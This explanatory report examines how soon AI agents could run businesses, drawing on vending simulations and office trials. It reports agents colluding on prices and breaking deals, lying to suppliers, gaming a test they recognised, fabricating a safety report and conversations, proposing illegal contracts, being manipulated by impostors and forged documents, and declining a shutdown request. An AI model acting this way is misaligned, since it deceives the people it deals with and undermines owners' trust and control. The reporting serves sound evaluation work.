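# How soon AI could run businesses in vending, large retail and health care, and why the estimates differ

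## The three estimates and what they could mean

In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, estimated that AI was zero years from running a vending company, perhaps two from running something like Walmart, and perhaps five from running a business in health care. Andon Labs, based in San Francisco, is one of the best known of a handful of start-ups that have put AI agents in charge of small businesses since 2025. Its agents manage vending machines in offices, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. An agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that works towards a goal over many steps and uses tools such as email, a web browser, a phone line or a payment card.

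Petersson gave these numbers in a few spoken sentences and did not define the event he was predicting. They could be forecasts of when software will be able to run these businesses, when regulators will allow it to, or when companies will actually let it do so. These dates can be many years apart.

### Agents, managers and physical work

An agent runs in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. The software around the model gives it a goal and a list of tools. The model writes an instruction, for example to email a supplier. The software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next step. Axel Backlund, Petersson's co-founder, described the company's business simulation in much this way in *Reality*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, as a running loop with some tools and not much else. A simulated year of trading takes thousands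 of steps.

That length is the main reason running a business is harder for an agent than answering a question, because a mistake can affect later decisions. Suppose an agent gets each decision right 99 times in 100, and one wrong decision spoils those that follow. The chance of a hundred good decisions in a row is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Real businesses can recover from more mistakes than this, since a competent manager notices and repairs most of them, but an agent running the business has to notice them itself. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, described a small failure of this kind. About 25 editors and reporters at the business magazine Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. While handling dozens of simultaneous requests, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded items as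 bought when it had not bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods only just arrived in time.

A business also deals with people who want something from it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a description of the company's current simulation, lists dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds among the difficulties the agent faces. The right response is often to refuse or wait. Petersson told Latent Space that the model behind the first office vending machine behaved like an assistant and stocked whatever anyone asked for, whereas an entrepreneur would have waited until five other people wanted the same thing.

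Running a business means making its management decisions (what to sell and order, what to charge, whom to hire and when they work), regardless of who does the physical work. In Andon Labs' businesses, people do that work. The agent at the San Francisco shop, Andon Market, hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs. The agent at the Stockholm café handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*.

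The two kinds of work are not fully separate. A human manager can walk through a shop and see an empty shelf or a leaking fridge, but an AI agent has to rely on its staff, cameras and records. Physical unpredictability, meaning how often events such as breakages, absences and late deliveries make conditions differ from the records or the plan, therefore makes management harder for an agent even where people do all the physical work.

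### Petersson and Andon Labs

Petersson studied engineering mathematics and engineering physics at Lund University, with an exchange year in machine learning and robotics at ETH Zurich, according to his conference profile, AI Engineer's *Lukas Petersson*. He founded Andon Labs in 2023 with Emil Fröberg, who has since stepped down, and Backlund joined later. According to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, the company's main customers are AI labs that want to know how well their models perform tasks autonomously.

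Andon Labs started with tests for dangerous capabilities. Petersson told Latent Space that the founders built tests they believed in and let Anthropic, the maker of Claude, use them for free until it decided they were worth paying for. The simulated vending business grew out of the same work, because the founders thought somebody should monitor models' ability to earn their own money. The real businesses came later, and *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes them as a way to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm.

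Petersson has watched agents fail at ordinary commerce more closely than almost anyone, and he talks freely about the failures. He also has a stake in the subject. Andon Labs recruits under the slogan "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", and it predicts in its job notice, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, that by 2027 AI models will be useful without the software that other companies are now building around them. Petersson considers it part of the company's mission to persuade the public and policymakers that AI models are far more than chatbots, and short timelines help that case. The company's agents have run vending machines, a shop, a café and, according to Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* (2026), radio stations, so Petersson was extrapolating when he gave estimates for a company of Walmart's size and for health care.

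### The wording

Kristin Stoller, Fortune's editorial director, interviewed Petersson on 1 June 2026 at the magazine's COO Summit, a conference for chief operating officers in Scottsdale, Arizona. Lichtenberg published his report the next day. Petersson predicted that AIs would be smarter than humans "within, I would say, like, two or three years". He added that it would be great to have a "meter" showing how far off that inflection point was, and gave estimates for three kinds of business: "in a vending machine company, this is zero years"; for large retail, "a Walmart or something, this is maybe two years"; and for health care, "maybe five years". Counted from the day he spoke, the dates are June 2026, about June 2028 and about June 2031. As of December 2026, the date for large retail is about eighteen months away.

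Lichtenberg, the reporter, also paraphrased Petersson's estimates. His paraphrase calls the timeline rough but drops both uses of "maybe" and changes the vending machine company to a vending machine "operation". It also gives a reason for the gaps between the estimates: "The variables are regulatory complexity and physical unpredictability, not intelligence." Petersson may well have said something close to this on stage. According to the same article, he told a questioner that AI does better with simpler operations, and that the café and the shop, with their contractors, baristas and city regulators, are messier than vending. But nothing in his quoted words rules out intelligence as a cause.

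The difference matters because two months earlier one of the two founders had said the bottleneck was that the models "are not smart enough". The founder was responding to a host on Cognitive Revolution's *Welcome to AI in the AM*, an April 2026 podcast whose transcript does not identify the speakers. The host had wondered whether running a shop was too small a job for such an intelligent system. The explanation in Fortune therefore needs testing separately from the numbers.

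It is also uncertain what the meter would measure. It may be how far AI is from replacing people in each industry. This fits Petersson's advice that large companies try shadow operation, in which an AI makes the company's decisions in parallel, without carrying them out, and the company compares them with what its human managers did. He said the aim was to learn "how far away are we from being completely replaced". Taken literally, the meter would measure the distance to the moment when AI becomes smarter than humans, but this fits less well. Petersson had just put that moment two or three years off, so vending could not be at zero, and there would be no reason for each industry to have its own number.

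Yet he described replacement in more than one way. He warned established companies about AI-first rivals "that basically have no humans in them at all". He also doubted that the chief operating officer of the future would have "that many colleagues", which would still leave at least one human executive. Expecting Walmart to have an AI manager working between a few executives and hundreds of thousands of shop workers by June 2028 is very different from expecting it to have no human staff by then.

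All three estimates are most naturally read as being about management, which fits Petersson's phrase, zero human "decision-makers". The vending estimate had to describe something already true in June 2026. By then an agent was making the decisions in a vending business, but people still did the physical work, such as stocking the shelves.

The estimates still differ in scope. The first is about a kind of small company, the second about one of the world's largest companies or something like it, and the third about an entire sector, which includes businesses as different as village clinics, teaching hospitals and health insurers. Petersson also did not attach probabilities, so "maybe two years" could be his best guess or the earliest date he finds plausible.

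### Ability, permission and adoption

Even with the meaning fixed as management, three different dates could answer the question of when AI will run a sector's businesses.

The date of ability is when an AI could make a business's management decisions at least as well as its human managers. That is a fairly demanding standard, and people discussing the subject often mean a lower one. When a host at Latent Space asked when agents would run real businesses, Petersson asked whether he meant better than humans or "just when it can do it at all". The host instead meant when people would do it seriously, to make money, rather than as a research experiment. Backlund thought an agent could already manage an online shop, though most online shops fail whoever runs them.

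For vending, Petersson seems to have the demanding standard in mind. He told Fortune about the machine in Anthropic's office, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." That spring, he had said on the podcast that the models in the company's simulation were still far worse than a person would be. Managing as well as a person also has to include managing as honestly. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports an Andon Labs co-founder's view that even the most advanced models cannot yet be trusted to run real businesses without human supervision.

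An agent's ability also depends on how much help it gets. The founders told Cognitive Revolution that they could probably build a better system for running shops if that were their only aim. They hold back because they want to see whether AI can spread through the economy without people preparing for it first. A retailer with a large engineering department would have no such reason to hold back, so it might have an agent able to run its shops sooner.

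The date of permission is when law, licences, insurers and contracts would let an AI make those decisions. The date of adoption is when AI runs a substantial share of the businesses in a sector that way. Suppose the owners of a pharmacy chain find in 2028, through shadow operation, that an agent is just as good as their branch managers at ordering stock and drawing up rotas. The law requires a named person to answer for each branch, and the legislature does not change it until 2031. Most rival chains have software that no agent can use and long contracts with their managers, and half of them are still under human management in 2038. Someone who predicted in 2026 that "AI will run pharmacies in two years" would be right if they meant the date when AI could do the work, but years too early if they meant the date of permission or adoption.

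The order can also change, because permission can come before ability. In many places, the owner of a snack kiosk is already allowed to let a bad program set prices. Adoption can come before ability too, if the bad program is cheap enough. Permission also varies from place to place, even when the software is equally capable. Petersson said on Latent Space that the permits for a café take four months in San Francisco and two weeks in Stockholm.

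Petersson's three estimates may not all refer to the same kind of date. Zero years for vending fits the date when AI is able to run the business, and also the date when it is permitted to, in a private office whose owner has agreed to the experiment. It does not fit the date of adoption, because in Fortune's *Anthropic let an AI run a vending machine business in its office* (2026), a video from the same event, Petersson says that AI-run companies replacing established ones "might take a while", though less time than most people think. Five years for health care looks more like a date of permission, at least if Fortune is right that regulation accounts for much of the wait.

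The figure for Walmart could be either. Petersson forecasts that AI will become smarter than humans between the middle of 2028 and the middle of 2029, and his Walmart date of June 2028 falls at the start of that window. His estimate for large retail therefore leaves almost no time for delays from regulators or physical constraints after AI reaches that point, while his estimate for health care leaves two or three years.

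## Vending machines in simulation

Of Petersson's three estimates, the one for vending is the easiest to check, because researchers have been having language models run simulated vending machines since early 2025. They can repeat the same business with different models and score each run in money. The scores have risen fast, but the best so far is only about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a good human strategy could earn.

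### The original Vending-Bench

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) asked why models that did well on short, difficult tasks had changed ordinary work so little. They suspected that the models lacked long-term coherence, the ability to pursue a goal sensibly over thousands of steps. They therefore chose a business in which each step is easy.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for a machine with twelve slots. It can search the web, send and read emails, and check its bank balance and storeroom. For physical jobs, such as filling the machine, collecting cash and changing prices, it sends written instructions to a second program that stands in for a human worker. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the fee ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth,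 which includes its cash, the money still in the machine, and the unsold stock at its wholesale price.

Software also simulates the suppliers and customers. When the agent writes to a real wholesaler, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the reply using what a web search finds about that company. A formula determines what customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o picks a normal price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how sharply sales fall as the price rises. The simulator then adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and adds random noise.

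Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. The other seven averaged between $274 and $594, and several of them lost money. One person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours and finished with $844.

Andon Labs later described Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, as the first model to beat this human baseline. That is wrong on the paper's averages, because two earlier models had already beaten it. The claim would be right if a model had to beat the human result even in its worst run, which no model in the paper did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run, for example, ended at $476 with no sales. Andon Labs may have meant this kind of reliability.

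The averages also make o3-mini look better than it was compared with the person, because its runs lasted longer. The person got through only 67 simulated days and gained about $5 a day. The o3-mini runs kept selling for 86 days on average and gained less than $5 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead is too large to be explained by extra days. Still, one newcomer's five-hour attempt is weak evidence of how a professional vending manager would do.

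Most of the failures began when the agent told the worker to fill the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email. The goods arrived later that day, so the worker reported an error. In its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed instead of checking again in the afternoon, and when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. In one run, o3-mini typed out the names of its tools instead of using them and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, demanded $30,926.50 within one second from a supplier that had in fact delivered.

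Limited memory does not seem to explain the failures. The agent saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, plus any notes it looked up, but sales often stopped long after that memory had filled up. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse. The models were failing to cope with a delivery that came a few hours later than expected, which is about the mildest form of physical unpredictability.

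### Vending-Bench 2

In 2025, Andon Labs replaced the test with Vending-Bench 2, which draws on the company's experience with real vending machines in offices. The agent now trades for a full year and is scored only on its final bank balance. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, and even reliable ones can go out of business, so it needs a second source for its goods. But it also has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

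In late July 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had overtaken it by 24 September, when Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three more models. Together with the Andon Labs leaderboard, that post gives these as the highest average balances at the time:

| Model | Average final balance | Share of Andon Labs' estimate for a strong human strategy ($63,000) |
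|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | 14% |

The top-ranked models now rarely suffer the complete collapses seen in 2025. According to Andon Labs, the best models work steadily all year and find good prices, either by haggling or by looking for better suppliers. Computing cost $810 per simulated year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Deducting these costs would shrink GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from about $1,090 to about $380.

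Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could bring in roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's description of the test. The line Andon Labs fits through successive record scores rises by $822 a month, and at that pace the record would not reach $63,000 until 2031. A straight line is only a rough guide to AI progress, and the target is itself an estimate. But the gap is consistent with Petersson's remark, made that spring, that models in the simulation were still far worse than a person. It is harder to square with his "zero years" for a vending company.

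A capable model can still score poorly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names Claude Fable 5.2 as one of the two models that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, yet Fable 5.2 came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2 in November. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 described why in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised the test and recalled from the original paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly. It is hard to say how much of the poor result came from suspicion and how much from bad trading.

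### Competing machines and broken deals

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each agent separately. In the best-known round, held in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent knew that its rivals were AIs but saw them only under human pseudonyms.

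The three were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Claude Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. It paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six games.

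The Japanese site TechFeed gives the final balances as about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) names Claude Opus 5 as the winner with $11,182, but that figure is its average from the solo test. Both leading models therefore earned less when competing than they had alone.

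Andon Labs had told the agents in the solo test that it would judge them only on their bank balance, so some ruthlessness is unsurprising. Vending Times reports that Petersson also said it was unclear whether the models recognised that they were in an experiment. An agent that classifies its rivals as part of a game may treat them worse than it would treat real shopkeepers, but an owner could hardly rely on it to treat real ones better.

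The behaviour changes from one model to the next. In four Arena games that Andon Labs reported in September, Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either, but all three models lied to suppliers. In a solo run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second wholesaler that it was paying $1.00, and the wholesaler matched that price.

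If managing a business as well as a person includes managing it as honestly, some of these profits should not count when estimating how soon AI could do so. Honesty does not necessarily lower profits in this simulation. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score of any model, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less.

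### AutoVend: twenty machines and one warehouse

Much of a vending company's work is deciding which of its many machines to visit and what to put in the van. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026), from the Chinese AI company StepFun, simulates this problem. One agent manages 20 machines for 180 days in factories, student housing, apartment blocks, hotels, sports venues and offices. It starts with 40,000 yuan and empty shelves, and chooses from 1,372 products.

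The agent orders goods into a shared warehouse, where they arrive about three days later. It then sends staff to stock the machines, which hold up to 200 items each. A visit costs 35 yuan per machine per day, however much the staff do. The company also pays 80 yuan a day in fixed fees and 0.03 yuan a day for each item in the warehouse. Goods expire after 30 or 90 days, and selling an expired item brings a fine of 1,000 yuan.

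The score is the company's net assets on the last day:

NA = B + Σₖ cₖhₖ

Here B is the cash in the bank, cₖ is what one unit of product k cost to buy, and hₖ is the number of unexpired units of product k that the company holds on shelves, in the warehouse or in transit. Suppose the agent buys 100 drinks at 2 yuan each. Cash falls by 200 yuan, the value of the stock rises by 200 yuan, and the score stays the same. Each drink it then sells for 3 yuan adds 1 yuan to the score. Each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, which equals the profit on 35 of these drinks.

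### How the simulated customers choose

Shi and colleagues based the simulated customers on six months of sales records from 99 real machines, 220,128 items in all. Each product in each machine has an attraction score, which starts from how well the product sells and how well its category suits that type of site. The score drops when the machine is half empty, when fewer than five units of the product are left, or when the price is above normal. A price 10 per cent above normal cuts the score by 20 to 28 per cent, depending on the site. Weather and holidays also raise or lower it.

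The simulator adds up the attraction of everything in the machine and compares it with the option of buying nothing. A better-stocked machine therefore draws more customers, but each improvement adds fewer than the one before. The number of customers also varies randomly, and a good or bad day tends to carry over into the next. Each customer then picks a product at random, with more attractive products more likely to be picked. If that product has sold out, the sale is lost.

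The agent sees none of these numbers. Its instructions include some general hints, such as that fuller machines sell faster, but it has to use its own sales to work out what people at each site want.

### The rule-based baseline

Shi and colleagues compared the models with a rule-based baseline, conventional software that follows fixed formulas without a language model. Its core is the newsvendor rule, which economists developed in the mid-20th century for goods that lose their value if they don't sell in time. The rule balances the cost of running out against the cost of overstocking. If a missed sale costs 1 yuan in profit and an unsold item costs 0.25 yuan in storage and spoilage, the best stock level covers demand 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent, of the time.

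The program estimates demand from the past 30 days, restocks the machines weekly, and allows for goods already on order. It keeps the products that sell and tries small price changes to see whether profit rises.

This is a fair baseline in the most important ways. It runs in the same simulated world, with the same observable information and no access to the hidden demand figures. It also resembles what a vending company could use instead of an AI agent, so an owner would want to know which earns more. But the comparison is narrow, because the formulas suit a world in which stock control is nearly the whole job, and they cannot be used to negotiate with a wholesaler or answer an angry customer. A real company could also give its AI agent the same formulas as a tool.

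Each model ran the business three times:

| Manager | Average final net assets (yuan) | Standard deviation | Gain per dollar of AI costs (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 34,090 | 1,117 |
| Rule-based baseline | 210,970 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 16,700 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 27,200 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 11,330 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 41,750 | 1,920 |

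All 15 runs made money, which would have been remarkable in early 2025. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the formulas, and it did so in all three of its runs, by 47 per cent on average.

GPT-6.1 Sol set the worst prices of the group, which on the paper's measure cost it about 30 yuan in profit per machine per day, or more than 100,000 yuan over the whole period. Its choice of products was also slightly weaker than the baseline's. Much of its lead probably came from keeping its machines 89 per cent full, against 65 per cent for the baseline. Full machines attract customers in this simulation, and the formulas, as Shi and colleagues describe them, do not include that effect. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also kept its machines well filled, but it had worse products and high visit and storage costs.

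Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, wasted almost nothing and priced well, but its machines were completely empty a quarter of the time, even when the right goods were in the warehouse.

### A wasted visit

One episode from a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash run shows how the agent lost money on staff visits. On day 125 it sent staff to a campus machine, which had made a gross profit of 5.14 yuan by the next visit a day later. Each visit cost 35 yuan, so at that rate the machine needed about a week to pay for one. The agent still sent staff back on day 126 to add just four items, each of which would have had to bring in nearly 9 yuan of profit to cover the trip.

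Each step made sense on its own, because the shelf had gaps and the warehouse had stock. But the agent did not check whether filling the gaps was worth the 35 yuan cost of a visit. The baseline avoids this problem by visiting weekly. A round of all 20 machines costs 700 yuan, so weekly rounds cost about 18,000 yuan over the 180 days. Rounds every working day would cost roughly five times as much.

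The other failures Shi and colleagues describe are similar. Kimi K3 kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products, including 80 more units of one that was not selling, even though it already had 2,158 units of that product. GLM-5.3-Flash asked for more stock than the warehouse held, corrected the mistake, and then made the same requests five days later. In 13 of the 15 runs, daily growth was slower late in the period than early in it. Changing seasons and stock levels may explain some of the slowdown, but the runs show little sign that the managers learned from experience.

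In the simulation, nothing requires a permit and machines never break down. Four of the five models still did worse than a set of formulas. At least for those four, the shortfall in vending came from a lack of ability, which is evidence against Fortune's claim that intelligence is not among the variables.

### How far the results reach

Shi and colleagues did not test the strongest models available. Two of their five were cheap "Flash" versions, and they left out GPT-6 Astra, which leads Vending-Bench 2, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index. These stronger models might well beat the formulas too, although Fable 5.2's twelfth place on Vending-Bench 2 is a reason for doubt. The best model matters more than the typical one in estimating when AI could run a vending business, so GPT-6.1 Sol's result supports Petersson's "zero years" more strongly than the other four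 results count against it. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $240 per run, compared with about $3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Three runs per model are enough to support the largest differences. GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over the baseline is nearly three times the standard deviation of its own results, and the baseline's result barely changed when Shi and colleagues repeated it with different random numbers. But the order of GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, or of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3, could easily change with a few more runs. Every model run also took place in the same simulated world, so the results don't show whether GPT-6.1 Sol would win with other sites, costs or seasons.

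The simulation only partly matches the real world. In a test on later data, the simulated customers matched total real sales to within 0.7 per cent, but the typical error for a single machine in a single week was 47 per cent. Shi and colleagues assumed the profit margins and the customers' response to prices, and did not check them against real behaviour. An agent that prices well in AutoVend has therefore shown only that it can do so under assumed price responses. The same is true of Vending-Bench, where a language model made up the elasticities.

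Both simulations also leave out much of what takes up a vending operator's day, such as broken card readers, jammed cans, theft, and requests from building owners to remove a machine. Sales tax, food-safety rules and liability for spoiled food don't affect the scores. Most importantly, the simulator supplies a machine in a spot where people already want drinks, whereas a real company has to find such places and persuade someone to let it in.

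Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with real money published in December 2026, showed more clearly how much that matters. Three leading models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money during the 77-hour test (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Few human founders would have made a profit in three days either, and running an online start-up differs from running a vending machine, but the agents had to find their own customers and found hardly any.

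## AI-run vending in real offices

Andon Labs has had AI agents managing office fridges since early 2025, first at Anthropic and then at other technology companies. The people who work in each office are ready customers. The early agents lost money and later ones mostly stopped, but at the end of 2025 people were still approving purchases and undoing bad deals. There are no published accounts for the period in which Petersson says the machines became nearly as good as a human could make them.

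### The first month at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first trial, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office, consisting of a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Staff called the agent Claudius. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

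Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change the prices on the iPad and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. It emailed Andon Labs when the fridge needed filling, and Andon Labs charged by the hour for the work. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not reach anybody outside the experiment. The customers and goods were real, but the suppliers were friendlier than those in Andon Labs' later simulations.

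The agent did some of the job well. It quickly found two sellers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee wanted, and it adopted another employee's suggestion of a pre-order service. It also refused to supply harmful goods.

Claudius was much worse with money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online in the United States, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told people to pay into an account that did not exist. After somebody asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, metal cubes became a craze in the office, and Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. Its net worth fell most steeply when it bought a large batch of cubes to sell at a loss.

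Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. If a snack costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, the discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal later that day, and Anthropic never established the cause.

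Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but thought better tools, firmer instructions and more capable models could fix most of the failures. It spent the rest of the year trying these fixes.

### Seven machines and a one-dollar sale

By late August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Its *Safety Report* (2025) gives their total sales as just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine, from more than 500 users. None of the six AI models the company had tried had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in.

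In the costliest episode, Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" at which everything was $1, including special orders, and it accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for a thousand of these credits, it agreed to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000 and let the customer pay out of that credit. By its own count, the agent had taken $40 for goods that would cost it about $493,000. It cancelled the orders only after somebody questioned the finances and it asked Andon Labs for guidance.

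Some of the agents also made up information. Petersson asked one of them, which ran on a small OpenAI model called gpt-oss-20b, for the machine's latest monthly safety inspection report. No such report existed, but the agent made up a link to one and a summary that reported no fire hazards. A false safety report is more serious than a foolish discount because an owner or an inspector might rely on it.

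In another case, people copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only names, so it couldn't tell the impostors from the real employee. Nobody got a laptop, because a person had to complete every purchase. Andon Labs judged the agents "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves".

### New tools and an AI chief executive

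Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes better results than the first. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London, and few weeks still ended in a loss.

The agent had gained software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect customers' money before ordering by sending them a payment link. A second agent took over custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit.

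According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was forcing Claudius to follow procedures. In the first trial, it had answered requests for new products immediately, with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The new instructions made it research prices and delivery times before replying. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic.

This probably worked because a language model bases each reply on the text it is given. If that text includes the supplier's price, the agent can tell that a quote below it would lose money. Otherwise it has to guess, and its guesses tended to favour the customer.

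Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash refused just over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and a full refund costs a shop more than a discount does. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". In one message about targets, Seymour Cash calculated the difference between $2,649.20 and $15,000 as $12,287.25, about $64 too little. Anthropic suspected that the business had started making money despite Seymour Cash.

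Both agents ran on the same model, which limits how much the second can add as a check. If two managers each miss one bad deal in five, only one in 25 gets past both when their mistakes are independent, but one in five still does when they have exactly the same blind spots. A rule that makes the agent look up the cost adds outside information, which a second copy of the agent does not.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over overlapping periods, and its employees also grew tired of pressing for discounts, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the recovery. The evidence for the recovery is a chart of profits across all the locations, and Anthropic does not say whether it deducted the cost of computing or of the hours people spent helping. In the same report, Anthropic joked that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular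 items.

### An onion contract and a job offer

Claudius and Seymour Cash proposed two illegal deals, even though office vending is lightly regulated. In the first, an engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash replied enthusiastically and suggested 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. This was an onion futures contract, which the US Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans. The agents dropped the plan when another employee told them about the law.

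The second began when an employee reported that people were taking things from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer at $10 an hour. This was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Again, a colleague had to point this out.

The onion law is obscure, and a human shopkeeper might not know it either, though few would agree to trade onion futures. But every employer in California has to know the minimum wage. In both cases the agents failed to check whether the law allowed what they were proposing. No regulator or permit held the business up. The failure was a weakness in the agents' ability, and it would do more harm in a trade with more rules.

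### Journalists as customers

In November 2025 Anthropic lent both versions of Claudius to a newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, wrote about it in The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), which the Greek outlet To Vima republished. The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 at a time without approval, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

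The first version followed its rules while only a handful of people could message it. Then Stern opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists, who talked it into giving its goods away, leaving it more than $1,000 in the red. The second version, with the newer model and the AI chief executive, resisted these attempts for a while. Then a reporter presented forged company documents, both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. One of the purchases was a PlayStation 5, which costs several times the $80 limit, so a person presumably approved it, and human approval is a weak safeguard when the people approving are enjoying the joke.

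Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent had lost track of its goals as the conversation grew too long for it to take into account all at once. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the test, also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude.

The journalists were trying to break the system, and customers of an ordinary snack machine cannot argue with its manager. An owner could remove most of the danger by switching off the chat, but would lose the special orders. The test is therefore poor evidence about whether an agent can keep a machine full of crisps. It is better evidence about whether an agent can deal with strangers who want something, which most managers have to do.

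Fortune's test in spring 2026 went better in this respect. Its staff also tried to break the agent, which Andon Labs called Vendo, and asked it for firearms and marijuana. One editor forged a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior colleagues and told Vendo to treat a request as official. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo refused all of these requests. Rejecting one letter is a much weaker test than three weeks of pressure from a newsroom, but the result is relevant because forged documents had caused Claudius to fail.

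Vendo also refused a staff member's request to shut itself down and hand control to a human. The refusal may have been correct, since the staff member was a customer and not the owner. An owner would want to be sure that the agent could tell an owner from a customer, which the agent in the MacBook case could not.

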